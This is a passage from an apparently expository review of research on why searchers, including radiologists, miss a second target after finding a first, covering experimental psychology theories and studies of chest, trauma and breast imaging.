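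Instructions do not always have this effect. Clark and colleagues describe an experiment by Lau and Huang (2010) in which the actual frequency of targets mattered, but telling people to expect many or few did not. The results may differ because the students in *Great expectations* learned whether a display could be empty at all, which may affect people more than being told how common targets are.

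Expecting more targets also has a drawback. Clark and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which Körner and Gilchrist tracked people's eyes as they searched identical displays with one target. People who knew that there might be a second target returned more often to items they had already checked, even before they had found the first. Körner and Gilchrist suggest that these people were reserving some memory for the second target. If so, a rule such as "always assume there is another one" might make the search for the first target less efficient.

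### Expectation without stopping, and stopping without a find

Expectation can affect what people report even when they cannot choose when to stop. Zivony and Eimer (2021) showed people sequences of gray letters and digits in which one or two digits were colored. The sequences advanced on their own, so people could not quit early. Two colored digits appeared in 75% of trials in some blocks and 25% in others, and people were much more likely to report seeing two when two were common. Expecting a second digit may have helped them take it in, or it may only have made them more willing to report it.

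People can also quit early without having found anything. In *Emphasizing responder speed or accuracy modulates but does not abolish the distractor-induced quitting effect*, Lawrence, Cochrane and colleagues (2023) studied displays containing an eye-catching item that is not a target. With such an item present, people decide sooner that a display without a target has none, and they miss more of the targets that are there. Asking people to put speed or accuracy first changes the size of this effect but does not remove it. An obvious lesion might have a similar effect before the reader has decided that it is a lesion. That would be a presence effect that works through early stopping, so evidence that people stopped early is not enough to show that finding something made them stop.

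### When the material keeps coming

In a continuing stream, a first event can improve detection of later ones by changing what the observer expects. Someone watching an automated system for failures does not decide when the stream ends, and a first failure gives her information about every case that follows.

Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the system fails once in 1,000 cases and a 10% chance that it fails once in 20. Overall, she expects a failure in about one case in 170. If the system fails on the first case she checks, the higher failure rate becomes about 85% likely, and she should now expect a failure in about one case in 24. If she acts on that estimate, she will watch more closely after the first failure than before it.

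*Great expectations* describes two relevant experiments that Wolfe's group published in 2007, although the participants were searching displays and not supervising a machine. Only 1% of the displays in a long series contained a target, except during occasional bursts when 50% did. When people received feedback only during the bursts, they missed fewer of the rare targets that came afterward. When they received feedback throughout, the bursts made almost no difference, presumably because people soon learned that targets had become rare again.

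These bursts contained many targets, so they are a stronger signal than one failure. The second result also has a parallel in supervision. If an engineer repairs the fault, or a long run of correct cases follows, the supervisor has good reason to relax again.

In an image, by contrast, both targets are there from the start, and the searcher must divide the same few seconds between them. A similar conflict can arise in a stream if a second failure occurs while the supervisor is still dealing with the first. Even if she expects more failures, she may miss the second because her attention is on the first.

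## How a found target steers and burdens the search

Early stopping cannot explain why searchers miss targets they look straight at, but the two other established theories can. According to perceptual set theory, finding a target biases people toward similar targets, so a radiologist who has found a fracture looks for other fractures and misses a tumor. According to resource depletion theory, the found target takes up attention or memory that the searcher needs to recognize other targets.

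The theories predict different results for pairs of identical targets. A searcher biased toward targets like the first should find the second easily, but a searcher short of attention or memory should still have trouble finding it.

### More of the same

Berbaum's group suggested perceptual set in 1990, but for more than twenty years there was little evidence for it. Adamo and colleagues describe a study of trauma patients' X-rays in which the effect was smaller when a patient had two minor fractures than when one was major and the other minor. Readers who found a major fracture may have gone on looking for other obvious breaks. But a major injury could also take up more attention, and the study did not measure how similar the fractures looked. In a laboratory search that Adamo describes, whether both Ts pointed the same way did not affect the misses.

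A search with only two kinds of target may hide the bias. After hundreds of displays, people are always ready for both kinds, so finding one can hardly make them more ready for that kind. To avoid this problem, Adamo and colleagues used data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players tap on forbidden items in simulated X-rays of luggage. They studied 79 forbidden items, the most common of which appeared in about 4% of bags, and kept only data from the most advanced players, on 62,606 devices. For each item, they compared how often players found it when it was the only forbidden item in a bag with how often they found it after tapping on another one. The comparison used about 1.8 million bags with one forbidden item and 127,000 with two.

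On average, players found an item 14 percentage points less often when they had already found another. The loss was smaller when the two items were alike:

| What the researchers compared | Loss when the items matched | Loss when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Identical or different items | 6.5 points | 19.2 points |
| Color | 14.7 points | 17.4 points |
| Category (guns or explosives) | 12.6 points | 18.8 points |

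The researchers left identical pairs out of the color and category comparisons, and they compared categories using only pairs of the same color. Color made a small difference, which fell just short of significance (p = 0.06) when they also left out pairs related in meaning.

Category made a larger difference, but guns also tend to look alike. The researchers checked the game's bullets, which are the same color as its guns but differ in size and shape. Players found bullets more often after finding a gun than after finding an unrelated item of that color. Finding a gun therefore seems to make people more likely to find things associated with guns, as well as things that look like them. Players could not have learned the association between guns and bullets from the game, because it put items into bags at random.

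Laboratory results on similarity are more mixed. Gorbunova, Kozlov and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Working Memory in Dual-Target Visual Search*, summarize experiments that Gorbunova published in 2017, in which the effect shrank as the two targets shared more features. But *An exploration of conceptual similarity in multiple target visual search* cites a 2021 study by Laderoute in which making the targets look more alike did not improve performance. However, all the targets in any one display were of the same type, so people may already have had most of the benefit of similarity. The study also measured how well people searched for many targets in general, rather than what they missed after finding one.

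### Missing a second identical target

In the baggage game, players still lost 6.5 points on an item identical to the one they had just tapped. Perceptual set, a bias toward items like the one just found, should have produced no loss, or even a gain. Adamo and colleagues conclude that it cannot be the only cause of the effect.

They are probably right, but the 6.5-point loss is poor evidence for it. The study used the traditional score, which is heavily biased when both targets are equally likely to be found first, as identical targets are. That bias alone could account for the whole loss unless players found lone items more than about 92% of the time.

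Adamo's all-black Ts are better evidence because they differed only in rotation and the corrected loss was still about 11 points. Becker and colleagues found no loss for Ts and Os after the same correction, so a difference between targets does not guarantee one.

The gap of almost 13 points between identical and different items in the game is harder to dismiss, because the rarer items benefited most from having an identical partner. The selection of items could have inflated the gap. The researchers included only the 33 items that appeared in enough identical pairs, and these were probably the more common ones, which players find more easily. In a bag with two different items, players would often find the easy one first, and the traditional score then exaggerates its loss even more. But if that explained the gap, the most common items should have benefited most.

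### What a found target costs

The resource depletion theory covers two resources, attention and working memory. Working memory holds the few things a person is using at the moment.

Cain and Mitroff (2013), in *Memory for found targets interferes with subsequent performance in multiple-target visual search*, tested the role of memory by varying what happened to a target after someone found it. People found more of the remaining targets when the found one vanished or turned a distinctive color, but not when an ordinary distractor replaced it.

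Cain and Mitroff argue that these results arise because searchers have to remember the found target. Nobody has to remember a target that has vanished, and a brightly colored one serves as its own reminder, but when a found target turns into another distractor, the searcher still has to remember it. If the found target instead did harm by continuing to draw the eye, we would expect the opposite results, with replacing it with a distractor helping and making it more conspicuous hurting. Cain, Biggs and colleagues (2014), in *A Little Bit of History Repeating*, add that people seem to form a memory of the found target automatically, even when it is no longer useful.

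Removing the target reduced the effect but did not eliminate it, so memory for the found target is at most part of the cause. Searchers may simply be losing time, rather than room in memory, because they lose track of which items they have dealt with and have to look at some of them again. Removing the found target, or changing its color so that it no longer looks like a distractor, saves them from rechecking it. Adamo reports that looking back at a found target was associated with more misses.

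If a full memory makes people miss second targets, then filling it with something unrelated should also make them miss more. Gorbunova and colleagues tested this with 30 students, who memorized the colors of four squares and kept them in mind while searching. Each search display held 20 rectangles with a gap in one side, and the students looked for those with the gap on a particular side. A display could have no targets, one, or two. When it had two, one was easy to see and the other was faint.

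| | Nothing to remember | Four colors to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Faint targets found when alone | 65.3% | 61.4% |
| Faint targets found after an easy one | 49.6% | 49.2% |

The extra load made no significant difference to either figure. The students' accuracy on the memory task fell from 85% to about 76% when they were also searching, but it fell equally far whether the display had one target or two. Two further experiments used shapes instead of colors, and again the load did not affect how often people found the second target. Gorbunova and colleagues conclude that a shortage of working memory does not cause the effect.

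That claim is a little too strong. When the students had to remember the same feature they were searching for, displays with two targets harmed their memory more than displays with one. The tasks were therefore competing for something, and people may have protected the search at the expense of the memory task. The experiments also had people remember colors and shapes, but not locations. A searcher may need to remember where the found target is, and people search less efficiently for a single target while keeping locations in mind.

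### Clutter, movement and attention

The evidence on whether finding a target uses up attention comes mainly from conditions that make a search more demanding. If finding one does use up attention, these conditions should impair the search more after a target is found than before.

Adamo tested this using data from 90 people who had searched for dark and pale Ts among Ls. He measured clutter by counting the other letters within about three centimeters of each pale T.

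| Letters close to the pale T | Found when alone | Found after a dark T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 72.4% |
| One | 93.5% | 69.4% |
| Two | 94.3% | 67.5% |

Clutter made no difference when a pale T was the only target, but people who had already found a dark T missed more pale ones when other letters were nearby. They searched for about 6.6 seconds after the first find regardless of clutter, so they were not stopping sooner in cluttered displays. Most of the overall effect also remains after correcting the score for the order of finds. The loss is 24 points under the traditional score and about 22 after the correction. The correction is small because people usually found the dark T first.

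One reason for doubt is that the participants knew no display was empty, which probably raised their hit rate for lone pale Ts. The rate was 94%, so high that any harm from clutter would have been hard to see. But if clutter had made those Ts harder to find, people should have taken longer to find them, and they took about six seconds regardless of the clutter.

Other demands have similar effects. Adamo and colleagues describe an experiment by Stothart and colleagues in which people missed more second targets when the items in the display moved. They also cite an experiment in which anxiety increased these misses but did not affect how well people found single targets. Both results suggest that finding one target leaves people with less attention for the rest of the search, although anxious people may also want to finish sooner.

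Lanina, Feurra and Gorbunova (2018), in *No Effect of the Right Posterior Parietal Cortex tDCS*, tried to change the effect by stimulating the brain. They passed a weak current through the scalps of 24 students over a region at the back of the head that is involved in attention. They expected the current to make the region less active, so that people would miss more second targets. The current did not increase these misses, but the experiment provides almost no evidence about the theory because there was hardly any effect to increase. After a fake stimulation session, the students found 81.5% of faint Ts that were alone and 80.9% of those that came after an easy one. Lanina and colleagues suggest that the current was too weak or the task too easy.

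### The attentional blink

A find can also use up attention for a fraction of a second. Psychologists discovered this lapse, called the attentional blink, by showing people rapid streams of letters, one at a time in the same place, at about ten per second. In a classic experiment, Raymond, Shapiro and Arnell (1992) asked people to name the one white letter in a stream and then say whether an X had come after it. People often missed an X that appeared roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds after the white letter, but they usually noticed one that came immediately after it or after a somewhat longer delay.

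The lapse disappeared when people saw the same streams but did not have to name the white letter, so it comes from finding the first target, not merely from its presence. Few image-search experiments separate these two causes as clearly.

In a rapid stream, though, people can't slow down or look again. Adamo, Cain and Mitroff tested whether a similar lapse occurs when people search at their own pace. They tracked the eyes of 28 people searching for Ts among Ls, mostly in displays with one dark T and one pale one. For displays in which someone found the dark T first and also looked at the pale one, they measured the time between the person's eyes leaving the dark T and landing on the pale one.

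People were less likely to report a pale T when they looked at it 135 to 405 milliseconds after leaving the dark one than when they reached it sooner or after about a second. Both differences match the results from rapid streams.

Everyone in this comparison had already found one target and looked at the other, so neither early stopping nor an unfair baseline can explain the dip. Distance cannot explain it either, because accuracy fell steadily as the Ts got farther apart instead of dipping and recovering. People looked at the Ts they missed during the dip for about as long as at those they missed later, so they had not moved on too quickly.

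The dip is too short to explain most subsequent search misses. It lasts about 270 milliseconds, the average time these searchers took to look at one letter and move to the next. Each display contained 24 letters besides the dark T. If people looked at them in random order, they would reach the pale T during the dip in only about 4% of displays. Even if they missed it every time and never came back to it, their detection rate would fall by only about four percentage points, while the traditional score for this experiment shows a drop of almost 16. The dip could explain a larger share of the misses than this suggests, because each look back at the dark T may cause another lapse.

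Adamo gave the same people a rapid-stream task and an ordinary search, and found that those with longer attentional blinks also tended to miss more second targets in the search. These misses were related to how slowly people recovered from the blink, rather than how badly they did at its lowest point. People who were poor at sustaining attention over a long task also missed more second targets, so the link may reflect something more general than the blink.

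### Processed but not reported

The brain may process the meaning of a target that a person misses during the blink. Luck, Vogel and Shapiro (1996) recorded electrical activity from people's scalps as they watched rapid streams. Each trial began with a context word, and a word later in the stream either fitted it or did not. About 400 milliseconds after a word that does not fit its context, the brain produces a response called the N400, which requires it to have processed the word's meaning. During the blink, people were much worse at saying whether the word had fitted, but their N400 was as large as at other times.

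Later recordings by Vogel and colleagues showed that another response, the P300, does disappear during the blink. Researchers associate the P300 with recognizing a target and taking it into working memory. Most likely, the brain works out the word's meaning but the word never gets into working memory, so the person can't report it.

If this also happens when people search images, a searcher's brain may identify a target that she honestly reports not noticing, so there is no simple answer to whether she saw it. Unlike a radiologist who notices a slight asymmetry and decides to leave it out of the report, she never had a decision to make. Eye tracking alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because both people looked at the target.

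Missed lesions may not work this way, however. Reading a common word is nearly automatic, while telling a faint lesion from normal tissue is hard even with full attention. The repeated misses of faint Ts that Hulleman and colleagues found are also too consistent to come from a lapse that depends on the exact timing of each glance.

Other evidence suggests that recognizing a target sets off a burst of activity. Martin, Whittaker and Johnston (2020), in *Component processes in free-viewing visual search*, found that people's pupils briefly changed size after they first looked at a target, but not after they first looked at a distractor. Participants were searching freely for up to three targets, so the response is not limited to rapid streams.

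### The attentional template theory

In their 2021 review, Adamo and colleagues proposed a theory to unify these accounts. Adamo had proposed an earlier version, called "Flux Capacitor theory", in his dissertation.

An attentional template is a mental image of what one is looking for, and it draws attention to anything that resembles it. Someone looking for a red mug, for example, notices red things. After searching for the same thing for a while, people seem to keep the template in long-term memory, where it takes up little room. But according to the theory, when a searcher finds a target, that fresh example enters working memory as the new template.

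The new template would draw the searcher's attention to similar targets, as in the perceptual set theory. It would also take up working memory that she needs to recognize whatever she looks at next, as in the resource depletion theory. The template would fade after a while, which would explain why people who search for longer after a find miss fewer second targets.

The theory also explains why people can miss a second target identical to the first. The template guides them toward it but leaves them less able to recognize it, so their accuracy still drops, though less than it would for a different target.

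Adamo and colleagues derive several predictions:

- People should miss fewer second targets the more these resemble the first, with small increases in similarity producing small improvements.
- The more attention and memory people devote to the first target, the more second targets they should miss. A larger P300 in response to the first target should therefore make a miss more likely.
- When people look at a second target and miss it, their P300 should be weak or absent.
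- The advantage of similar targets over different ones should shrink as the search goes on.

Adamo and Schmidt (2024), in *The Attentional Template Theory of Multiple-target Search Errors*, tested several of these ideas in three behavioral studies and one with brain recordings. People searched for up to two targets, which were Ts or Ls and could differ in shape and rotation. They missed the second target more often when it differed from the first. This increase in misses appeared when they had searched for one second or less, which is consistent with a template that soon fades.

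The P300 was smaller when the two targets were different than when they were similar. When people found only one target, the P300 was the same whether or not the display contained a second, so the missed target seems to have added nothing to it. That agrees with the prediction but only weakly supports the theory, because a target overlooked for any other reason would probably not produce a P300 either.

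If the bias toward similar targets is gone after a second, it cannot explain much of what people miss later in the search. In Adamo's study of clutter, almost four seconds passed on average between the click on the dark T and the click on the pale one.

A test with more realistic images gave mixed results. Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, made simulated breast images with up to two lesions in each. A lesion was either a mass or a calcification, which is a small deposit of calcium. The 34 experienced searchers were radiologists and trainees who had worked with breast images, and the 42 novices were students. Both groups showed a large effect. Overall, they found 52.2% of lesions that were alone and 29.6% of matched lesions that came second. The two groups differed in how similarity affected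 them:

| | Second lesion of the same kind | Second lesion of the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Novices: found | 36.7% | 18.9% |
| Experienced searchers: found | 29.4% | 29.8% |
| Novices: time between finds | 5.8 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
| Experienced searchers: time between finds | 3.9 seconds | 5.7 seconds |

The novices did what the theory predicts. The experienced searchers were slower to find a lesion of the other kind but no more likely to miss it. Adamo, Roque and colleagues suggest that experienced searchers know masses and calcifications can occur together, and so switch more quickly from looking for one to looking for the other.

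The comparison has a flaw that could favor the theory. If one kind of lesion is easier to see, people will usually find it first in a mixed image, so the second lesion will usually be the harder kind. This doesn't happen when both lesions are the same kind. The harder lesions could account for some of the novices' extra misses and for the slower times in both groups. The experiment also had only five mixed images. The experienced searchers did no better than students overall, so the task may not have drawn on the skills they use at work.

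Novices and experienced searchers both made false alarms, clicking on normal tissue, in more than half of the images with one lesion. In images with two lesions, the rate was 41% for novices and 34% for experienced searchers. People may have become more cautious after finding a lesion. They had also been told to expect at most two lesions, so some may have stopped after two clicks even when one of them was wrong.

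Neither study tested whether people miss more when they devote more memory to the first target. The closest experiment, in which students kept four colors in mind while searching, does not support the theory. If working memory and attention draw on the same limited supply, remembering the colors should have made a second target harder to recognize, but the students still found just as many. A defender of the theory could reply that a full memory leaves no room for the found target to become a template, which ought to reduce misses. But the theory would then be compatible with either result, and this kind of experiment could not test it until it specified when to expect each one.

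## What radiologists miss after a first finding

Most of the evidence on what causes these misses comes from students searching for letters or from people playing a phone game. Radiologists reading medical images have taken part in fewer experiments, and the results are less consistent, varying with the kind of image and, it seems, with the decade.

### Chest films with an added nodule

In Berbaum's 1990 experiment, readers judged chest abnormalities less accurately when the researchers had added a nodule elsewhere on the film. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues then timed ten readers to see how the nodule affected the course of a reading (*Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*, 1991).

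A typical reading lasted 46 seconds. On average, readers found the nodule after 18 seconds, found the original abnormality after 25, and made false alarms after 33. The nodule made them less accurate, but it did not change how long they spent on the film or how soon they found the original abnormality when they found it. Interrupting the search to record each find also lowered accuracy, so the measurement may have changed how people read.

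A study of chest CT scans suggests that the presence of a nodule can shorten the search of the rest of the scan without significantly changing the total search time. *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography* (Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues, 2012) compared the time readers spent on different slices of each scan. According to Hollingworth and colleagues, readers spent about 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained an added nodule and about 12 seconds less on the rest, with no significant difference in total. Most of these readers were still in training, so experienced radiologists might behave differently.

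Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1998), in *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*, tracked the gaze of 20 radiologists reading ten chest films, each with and without a nodule. When the radiologists missed an abnormality other than the nodule, they had looked at the area around it for 7.8 seconds if the film contained a nodule and 7.5 seconds if it did not. The nodule still made them miss more of these abnormalities, so something other than a lack of looking must have been responsible, at least on these ten films.

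### Eight radiologists and a 30-second limit

Samuel and colleagues (1995), in *Mechanism of Satisfaction of Search*, also tracked radiologists' eyes but measured the effect in both directions. Eight radiologists read chest images containing simulated nodules, natural abnormalities or both. They detected nodules less well when the image also contained a natural abnormality (p < 0.005), but nodules did not make them worse at detecting natural abnormalities.

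This looks like the reverse of Berbaum's result, in which nodules made radiologists miss natural abnormalities. The likely explanation is that radiologists miss the subtler abnormality when a more obvious one is present, whichever of the two is the nodule. Samuel and colleagues describe the effect as a source of error for subtle abnormalities but not for obvious ones. Hollingworth and colleagues describe the nodules in Berbaum's timing study as easier to see than the natural abnormalities.

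Adamo and colleagues report that the readers in Samuel's study had looked at about 90% of the lesions they missed. Researchers usually divide such misses by how long the reader looked at the lesion. If she looked too briefly to recognize it, they call the miss a recognition error. If she looked long enough, they assume that she considered the lesion and rejected it, and call the miss a decision error. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, because some lesions take longer to recognize than others.

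Samuel's readers looked for a long time at some of the nodules they missed when the image had no natural abnormality, but only briefly at missed nodules when an obvious abnormality was present. Adamo and colleagues put the increase in recognition errors at 20%. Berbaum's 1998 study found no such difference in looking time, perhaps because it measured gaze on a varied set of natural abnormalities instead of small nodules. Samuel's and Berbaum's studies were both small, so their disagreement may also be due to chance.

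The radiologists also spent less time on images with two abnormalities than on images with one. This is consistent with the theory that they stop too soon, but it shows only that radiologists in a hurry sometimes finish sooner after a find, not how long they would have searched at their usual pace. They had at most 30 seconds per image, while Berbaum's readers had typically taken 46, and they ran out of time on more than 80% of trials. A search that would have taken 35 seconds and one that would have taken a minute were both recorded as 30, so the whole difference must come from the few trials that ended early.

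Hollingworth and colleagues found better evidence of early stopping when they tested 18 radiologists at a 2023 congress, though the task was to find faces in pictures of forests. The radiologists had 15 minutes for 30 pictures and could divide the time as they liked. They found 68.5% of the hard-to-spot faces that were alone in a picture, but only 50.0% of those that shared a picture with an easy face. They gave up after about 32 seconds when they missed a hard face that was alone, and after about 21 seconds when they found an easy face but missed the hard one, even though the 21 seconds include the time they spent reporting the easy face.

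### A bright bowel

In some abdominal examinations, radiologists use a contrast material to make an organ such as the bowel stand out. In 1994, Franken and colleagues compared contrast studies with plain films and found that readers missed more abnormalities outside the contrast-filled areas on the contrast studies. They suspected that the bright areas drew attention away from the rest of the image.

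In *Cause of satisfaction of search effects in contrast studies of the abdomen*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1996) tracked the gaze of ten radiologists to find out why they report fewer abnormalities on contrast studies than on plain films. The radiologists spent significantly less time looking at the areas without contrast than at the same areas of a plain film. They had looked at most of the abnormalities they missed on plain films without recognizing or reporting them, whereas they missed most of those on contrast studies because they did not scan the right area. The researchers had chosen the patients whose contrast studies had produced the largest drop in reporting, so the experiment can explain that drop but probably exaggerates how common it is.

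This failure differs from the one on chest films and may not be a subsequent search miss. Contrast material is not an abnormality, and a radiologist can neglect the rest of the abdomen without having found anything wrong in the bowel. Doctors also usually order a contrast study to examine a particular organ, so an abnormality elsewhere is closer to an incidental finding. These experiments are good evidence that a conspicuous area can draw radiologists' eyes away from the rest of an image, but they provide little evidence about how finding one abnormality affects the search for others.

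### Patients with several fractures

Injured patients often have several parts of the body X-rayed, so researchers can study cases where the first abnormality and the later one are on separate images. A broken hip on one image cannot clutter an image of the foot or draw the eye away from part of it. If readers still miss a broken foot more often when the hip is also broken, the likely cause is that they found the broken hip first.

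Berbaum, El-Khoury and colleagues (1994), in *Missed fractures resulting from satisfaction of search effect*, assembled films from different people into 65 imaginary patients, 46 of whom had a subtle fracture. In one version of each case, this was the only fracture. In the other, the researchers replaced a normal film with one that showed a second fracture. Readers were less accurate about the subtle fracture in cases where they reported the second one. The effect became significant only after the researchers dropped the cases where readers had missed the second fracture, so the study is not strong evidence on its own.

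*Satisfaction of Search in Multitrauma Patients* (Berbaum, El-Khoury and colleagues, 2007), by the same group, used a better design. The researchers created 70 imaginary patients, each with images of three parts of the body. The added fracture was always in the first set of images, and the subtle one was in the second or third. The researchers therefore did not need to select cases by the order of the finds, which is what biases the psychologists' score.

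They also varied how serious the added fracture was, because a 2001 eye-tracking study had suggested that a major injury interferes more with finding other fractures than a minor one does. *Satisfaction of Search in Multitrauma Patients* describes that study as having only ten cases, nine of which contained a subtle fracture. Readers in the 2001 study generally looked at the fractures they missed. This is the trauma study that Adamo and colleagues count as support for the perceptual set theory.

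The larger experiments did not confirm its result on severity. Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues (2012), in *Satisfaction of search for subtle skeletal fractures*, and Schartz, Madsen and colleagues (2016), in *Trauma in CT*, continued the series:

| Year | Readers | Added injury | Effect on subtle fractures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 12 in radiology | Minor limb fractures | Less accurate (p < 0.01) |
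| 2007 | 12 others in radiology | Major neck and pelvic fractures, mostly on CT | None found |
| 2007 | 17 in orthopedics | Major neck and pelvic fractures, mostly on CT | None found |
| 2012 | 24 | Major injuries on ordinary X-rays | None found |
| 2016 | 20 radiologists | Severe neck injuries on the same CT scan | Worse, but not significantly (p = 0.07) |

The 2012 experiment ruled out one explanation for the missing effect, that the major injuries had appeared on CT and the subtle fractures on X-rays. The 2016 experiment put both injuries on the same scan. It used 35 pairs of similar scans, one showing severe neck injuries and the other not, and the researchers added the same simulated minor fractures to 16 of the pairs.

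A significant result in one experiment and a nonsignificant result in another do not show that the two effects differ in size, so these experiments do not establish that minor injuries hide other fractures more than major ones do. Schartz and colleagues note that the drop they saw was no greater than the drops in earlier work with less severe injuries, and they conclude that severity does not determine whether readers find the second injury. The experiments do give good reason to reject the idea that a more serious first injury makes readers miss more of the others.

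Expectation could explain why readers might miss fewer fractures after finding a serious injury than after finding a minor one, since a broken neck suggests a violent accident and therefore other fractures. But none of these experiments measured what readers expected.

Ashman and colleagues also reported the effect in bone films. According to Adamo and colleagues, Ashman's team compared different images instead of versions of the same image. This makes the result harder to interpret, because the abnormalities in patients who had several might simply have been fainter.

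### From missing to not reporting

Hit rates alone would not have revealed that the effect in chest reading had shifted from lost accuracy toward reluctance to report. Berbaum and colleagues found the shift by comparing their 2015 study of digital images with their film studies from 1990 and 2000. In the middle of the readers' range of confidence, the rates were as follows:

| | Without nodule | With nodule |
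|---|---|---|
| Film: other abnormalities found | 52.0% | 45.4% |
| Film: false reports of other abnormalities | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Digital: other abnormalities found | 34.6% | 29.0% |
| Digital: false reports of other abnormalities | 11.5% | 7.5% |

The nodule lowered the share of other abnormalities that readers found by about six percentage points, both with film and later with digital images. With film, the nodule also reduced accuracy when false reports were held constant. But readers of digital images would have found about 33% of the other abnormalities with or without a nodule if they had made false reports on 10% of normal images.

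Adamo and colleagues call the older pattern Type I, meaning fewer hits with no change in false alarms, and the newer one Type II, meaning fewer of both. These labels slightly overstate the difference, because false alarms also fell in the film studies. But Krupinski and colleagues later found the newer pattern again in a study of digital chest images, so the 2015 result was probably not due to chance.

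Berbaum and colleagues suggest that changes in radiologists' training and practice may explain the new pattern. Even without a nodule present, the radiologists who read the digital images found only 35% of the abnormalities, so the images may also have been harder to read, or the radiologists more cautious from the start.

Stopping the search sooner would also reduce both hits and false alarms, especially since false alarms tend to come late in a reading. Berbaum and colleagues rejected this explanation because the nodule did not change the inspection time (p = 0.58). Their own CT study gives some reason to doubt that reasoning, since readers spent more time on the nodule and less on everything else, with no clear change in the total.

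If the effect is partly reluctance to report, some of the misses result from the same caution that prevents false reports. Suppose 1,000 patients have a nodule and 100 of them also have another abnormality. At the 2015 rates, the readers' extra caution would make them miss about 6 more of those abnormalities but spare about 36 of the other 900 patients a false report. That is worthwhile only if missing an abnormality is less than about six times as bad as a false report. In the laboratory, where half the images contained an abnormality, the same caution adds more misses than it prevents false reports.

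It also matters which abnormalities readers are reluctant to report. Those in the 2015 images included tuberculosis and collapsed lungs, but also hiatal hernias and extra ribs. A radiologist who has just reported a possible cancer might reasonably leave out a doubtful hernia, but leaving out a doubtful collapsed lung could be dangerous. We can't tell from the overall rates whether readers made this distinction.

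A nodule is not, by itself, a good reason to demand more evidence of another abnormality. In the experiment, the other abnormalities were equally common with and without the nodule, and in practice, finding one disease can make another more likely. Readers in the experiment may have assumed that each image contained only one planted abnormality. If so, the experiment itself caused some of their caution, and we should expect less of it in a hospital.

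### Breast images

Adamo, Roque and colleagues note that nobody had studied the effect in breast imaging before their 2023 experiment with simulated mammograms, although radiologists fail to report 10% to 30% of breast cancers at screening.

One experiment used computer-generated breast tomograms, three-dimensional images that a reader scrolls through in slices. Each image contained up to two masses. Experts had a subsequent search miss rate of 14.2%, compared with 30.7% for students. Experts also correctly left 76.7% of the empty images unmarked, compared with 44.5% for students.

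The 2023 experiment found no such advantage, with a loss of about 23 percentage points in both groups. The experienced searchers were only faster, taking about 16 seconds on images with one lesion, compared with about 26 for the students. The images may explain the different result. They were single slices that participants could not zoom or adjust, and they included calcifications as well as masses. Only seven of the experienced searchers were radiologists who mainly read breast images. It is too early to say whether expertise protects radiologists from the effect.

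Evidence is also divided on whether a first find reduces accuracy less in three-dimensional images than in two-dimensional ones. One comparison using simplified images found a smaller drop in 3D. Rakusen, Eich and Adamo (2025), in *Dig a Little Deeper*, used more realistic simulated breasts, put the masses in the same places in both kinds of image, and found that accuracy dropped by about as much in 3D as in 2D. Their participants, who had no medical training, were better at finding both single masses and second masses in 3D.

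3D imaging could still benefit patients by reducing the number of missed cancers, even if a first find lowers detection as much as it does in 2D. Suppose readers find 60% of single masses in 2D and 80% in 3D, and a first find lowers both rates by 20 percentage points. They would then miss 60% of second masses in 2D but only 40% in 3D.

### Where "up to a third" comes from

Adamo and colleagues attribute up to a third of certain radiological errors to the effect, citing a 1997 paper by Anbari and West. *Satisfaction of Search in Radiology* (2018), a chapter in a handbook on medical image perception, lists that paper as a study of the sources of missed diagnoses in X-rays of neck injuries. The figure therefore applies to one kind of examination, and most of radiology involves neither injured necks nor patients with several fractures.

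Satisfaction of search probably causes much less than a third of reading errors in radiology as a whole. Berlin (2014), in *Radiologic errors past present and future*, attributes about 70% of reading errors to radiologists not seeing an abnormality, and mentions satisfaction of search only as one possible reason, alongside abnormalities that are hard to see and unexplained lapses. To cause a third of all reading errors, it would have to account for nearly half of these missed abnormalities.

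Even for neck injuries, a count of past errors cannot show how many were due to satisfaction of search. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 subtle fractures are in patients who also have an obvious injury, and that radiologists always find the obvious injury but miss 20% of subtle fractures whether or not the patient has an obvious injury too. They will miss 200 subtle fractures, 60 of them in patients whose obvious injury they found. An auditor who attributed those 60 to satisfaction of search would blame it for 30% of the misses, although it caused none.

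Now suppose the effect raises the miss rate from 20% to 30% when there is an obvious injury. Radiologists then miss 230 subtle fractures, 90 of them beside an obvious injury. The auditor would blame the effect for all 90, or 39% of the misses, but it caused only 30, or 13%. Nothing in the records distinguishes those 30 from the other 60. To estimate how many misses the effect caused, the auditor would need to know how often radiologists miss similar fractures in patients without an obvious injury. An audit that starts from known errors can't provide that rate because it leaves out the fractures radiologists caught.

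Audits of real cases can also mislead because patients with more fractures give doctors more chances to miss one. *Missed foot fractures in polytrauma patients*, a study of hospital records, found that doctors were especially likely to overlook a foot fracture if the patient had another fracture in either foot. This could happen even if finding one fracture didn't make doctors miss others. If they independently miss each fracture 10% of the time, they will miss at least one in 10% of patients with a single fracture and in 27% of patients with three.

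Sometimes the images did not show the missed injury. Park (2015), in *Missed fractures in severely injured patients*, reviewed the records of 4,643 badly injured adults at one hospital and found 58 whose fractures doctors had diagnosed late. The most common reasons for the delay were misreading suitable images and using unsuitable ones. A patient with other injuries may also turn out to have a fracture that no image could have shown, which the radiologist could not have found by searching differently.

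Experiments supply the comparison that audits lack, so they allow a rough estimate. If readers miss 48% of abnormalities that are alone and 55% of those beside a nodule, then about 7 of every 55 misses beside a nodule are due to the nodule. The experiments give these figures:

| Images | Missed when alone | Missed beside another abnormality | Share of the latter due to the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
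| Chest films, 1990 and 2000 | 48% | 55% | 12% |
| Digital chest images, 2015 | 65% | 71% | 8% |
| Simulated mammograms, 2023 | 48% | 70% | 32% |

The last share is probably too high, because matching images does not remove all the bias from selecting second finds. The chest figures include misses caused by reluctance to report. They also combine the effect of the nodule being present with the effect of finding it.

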